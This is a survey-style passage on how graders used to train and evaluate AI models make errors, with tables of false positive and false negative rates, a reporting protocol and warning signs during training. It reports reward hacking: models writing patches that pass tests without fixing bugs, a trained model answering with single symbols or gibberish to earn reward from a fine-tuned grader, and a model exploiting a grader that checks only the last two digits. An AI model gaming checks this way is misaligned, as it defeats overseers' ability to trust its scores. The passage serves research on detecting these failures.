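Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey found that whether a grader errs more by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it. When programs that match answers to a key make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers such programs accepted were right, but that the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average. AI judges err more often by accepting wrong answers, with some exceptions.

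Test suites can accept wrong code and reject correct code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write patches that pass the tests for real software bugs without fixing the bugs, then ran each passing patch alongside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently. The survey cites an earlier figure from this audit, that 28.5% of tasks could be passed without fixing the bug, but three of the 14 tasks counted in that figure turned out to be passable only with the correct fix.

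| Grader | Measured errors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching programs, general science | Reject 42% to 65% of right answers | Gupta and Joshi |
| Tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, patches by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks accept a patch that behaves differently from the fix | Rajan |
| The same tests, patches by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% of tasks | Rajan |
| Weak AI judge, medical criteria | 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives | Gupta and Joshi |
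| Weak AI judge, science criteria | 19.8% false positives, 4.4% false negatives | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% false positives, 39.2% false negatives | Gupta and Joshi |
| GPT-4o, given single symbols or stock phrases as answers | Accepts 14.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Llama-3-70B, given the same | Accepts 80.6% | Gupta and Joshi |

The two SWE-bench rates show that a measured error rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Different behavior is also not always wrong. The difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 8.2% of tasks with the weaker attacker and 21.8% with the stronger one. An OpenAI audit of the same benchmark, which Rajan cites, found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

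Errors of this kind also reach training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train a coding agent because the solutions passed their tests. An AI review, limited to cases where running the code had shown a relevant difference, judged 6.9% of them wrong. Other AI reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. Reference solutions may also be wrong. The survey reports errors in 11% of those in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

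### How errors shift as the model improves

Most of these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but a grader used in training judges answers from a model that keeps changing. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its J would be 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one.

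Weaker models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to notice, while stronger models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Judges also reject correct answers more often when problems are hard, partly because they solve the problem themselves and compare the answer with their own. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

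Zhou and colleagues compared different models, which is only indirect evidence about a single model during training. Huang and colleagues studied training directly, using GPT-4o to regrade answers to 1,000 problems at each checkpoint. One of their graders was a small model they fine-tuned for grading. Of the correct answers that a matching program had rejected, it recognized 62%, up from 49% before fine-tuning.

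The fine-tuned grader nevertheless failed in training. After about 450 iterations, its rewards rose far above GPT-4o's because the model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol or gibberish. The untuned grader was less accurate but did not cause this failure, although simple tricks could fool it too. When a grader gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

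### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that others can compare results and reproduce a grader's errors.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version and settings; the share of answers on which it returns a verdict; the grader used for the final evaluation, separately |
| Grader errors | False positive and false negative rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool AI graders |
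| Training | Rewards from a trusted grader beside the training rewards; the final and best checkpoints; success within several attempts as well as one; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; test problems newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards are right, as well as how often the labels are |
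| Data | Checks of the reference answers; example solutions selected for true correctness; the grader's verdicts and the code |

The settings matter because two configurations of the same answer-matching library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs Xin tested. Rewards and labels need separate accuracy figures because the two can differ widely. In one study that used a model's majority answer as the label, 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label and so is still marked wrong.

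### Warning signs during training

In boosting, weight concentrated on a few examples is a warning sign. The effective number of examples is 1/Σw², where w is each example's share of the total weight. For 1,000 equally weighted emails, it is 1,000. In the AdaBoost example, the ten mislabeled emails have 44% of the weight after 17 rounds. If the other emails share the rest equally, the effective number has fallen to about 50. Heavily weighted emails may be hard to classify rather than mislabeled, so someone has to read them to find out.

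A falling edge has the same two possible causes. To tell which one applies, the developer can sample examples in proportion to their weights, correct their labels, and measure the latest rule's edge on them before and after. If the edge recovers, wrong labels were lowering the measured edge. If it stays near zero, the weak learner has probably run out of useful patterns.

In reinforcement learning, the main sign of an inadequate supervisor is that reward rises while accuracy on held-out problems stays flat or falls. A more reliable grader must measure the held-out accuracy, or both figures will share the same errors. A widening gap between reward and accuracy is more worrying than a constant one, since the constant share of false acceptances in Zhang's experiment barely reduced accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide lost abilities. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models lost the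 ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.

Changes in the answers can reveal the cause. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained with the grader that ignored irrelevant facts, the average number of facts per explanation rose from 5.1 to 8.6 in one run, although the explanations became shorter. Another sign is a growing share of groups in which every answer gets the same mark.

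None of these signs can replace an audit, because the training record alone generally doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to rewrite strings of digits, but the grader checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, though only 2.2% of all its answers were right. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were right.

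### Without a better source of truth

Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer to a new question. Xin rewrote known answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as by adding a space, so any program that rejected a rewrite had made an error. The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Changing a known answer so that it must be wrong tests for false positives in the same way. This method finds only the kinds of error that someone has thought to test for.

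Running code can settle some questions that an AI judge gets wrong. Rajan had an AI model write new tests to block faulty patches, and 61.9% of these tests also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge then assessed whether the tests blocked the patches. Of its 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong.

Disagreement between labelers sets a lower bound on their average error rate. If two labelers disagree on 4% of emails, at least one of them is wrong on each of those emails, so their average error rate is at least 2%. Agreement doesn't set an upper bound, because both labelers may have the same misconception. When Wei Dai asked about measuring ε, Irving replied that experts with more time could check a judge's answers, but those experts would miss any mistakes they share with the judge.

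When only some problems can be given correct labels, it helps to choose those problems carefully. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted problems where the model's own answers were likely to mislead it, but not when they chose the problems at random.
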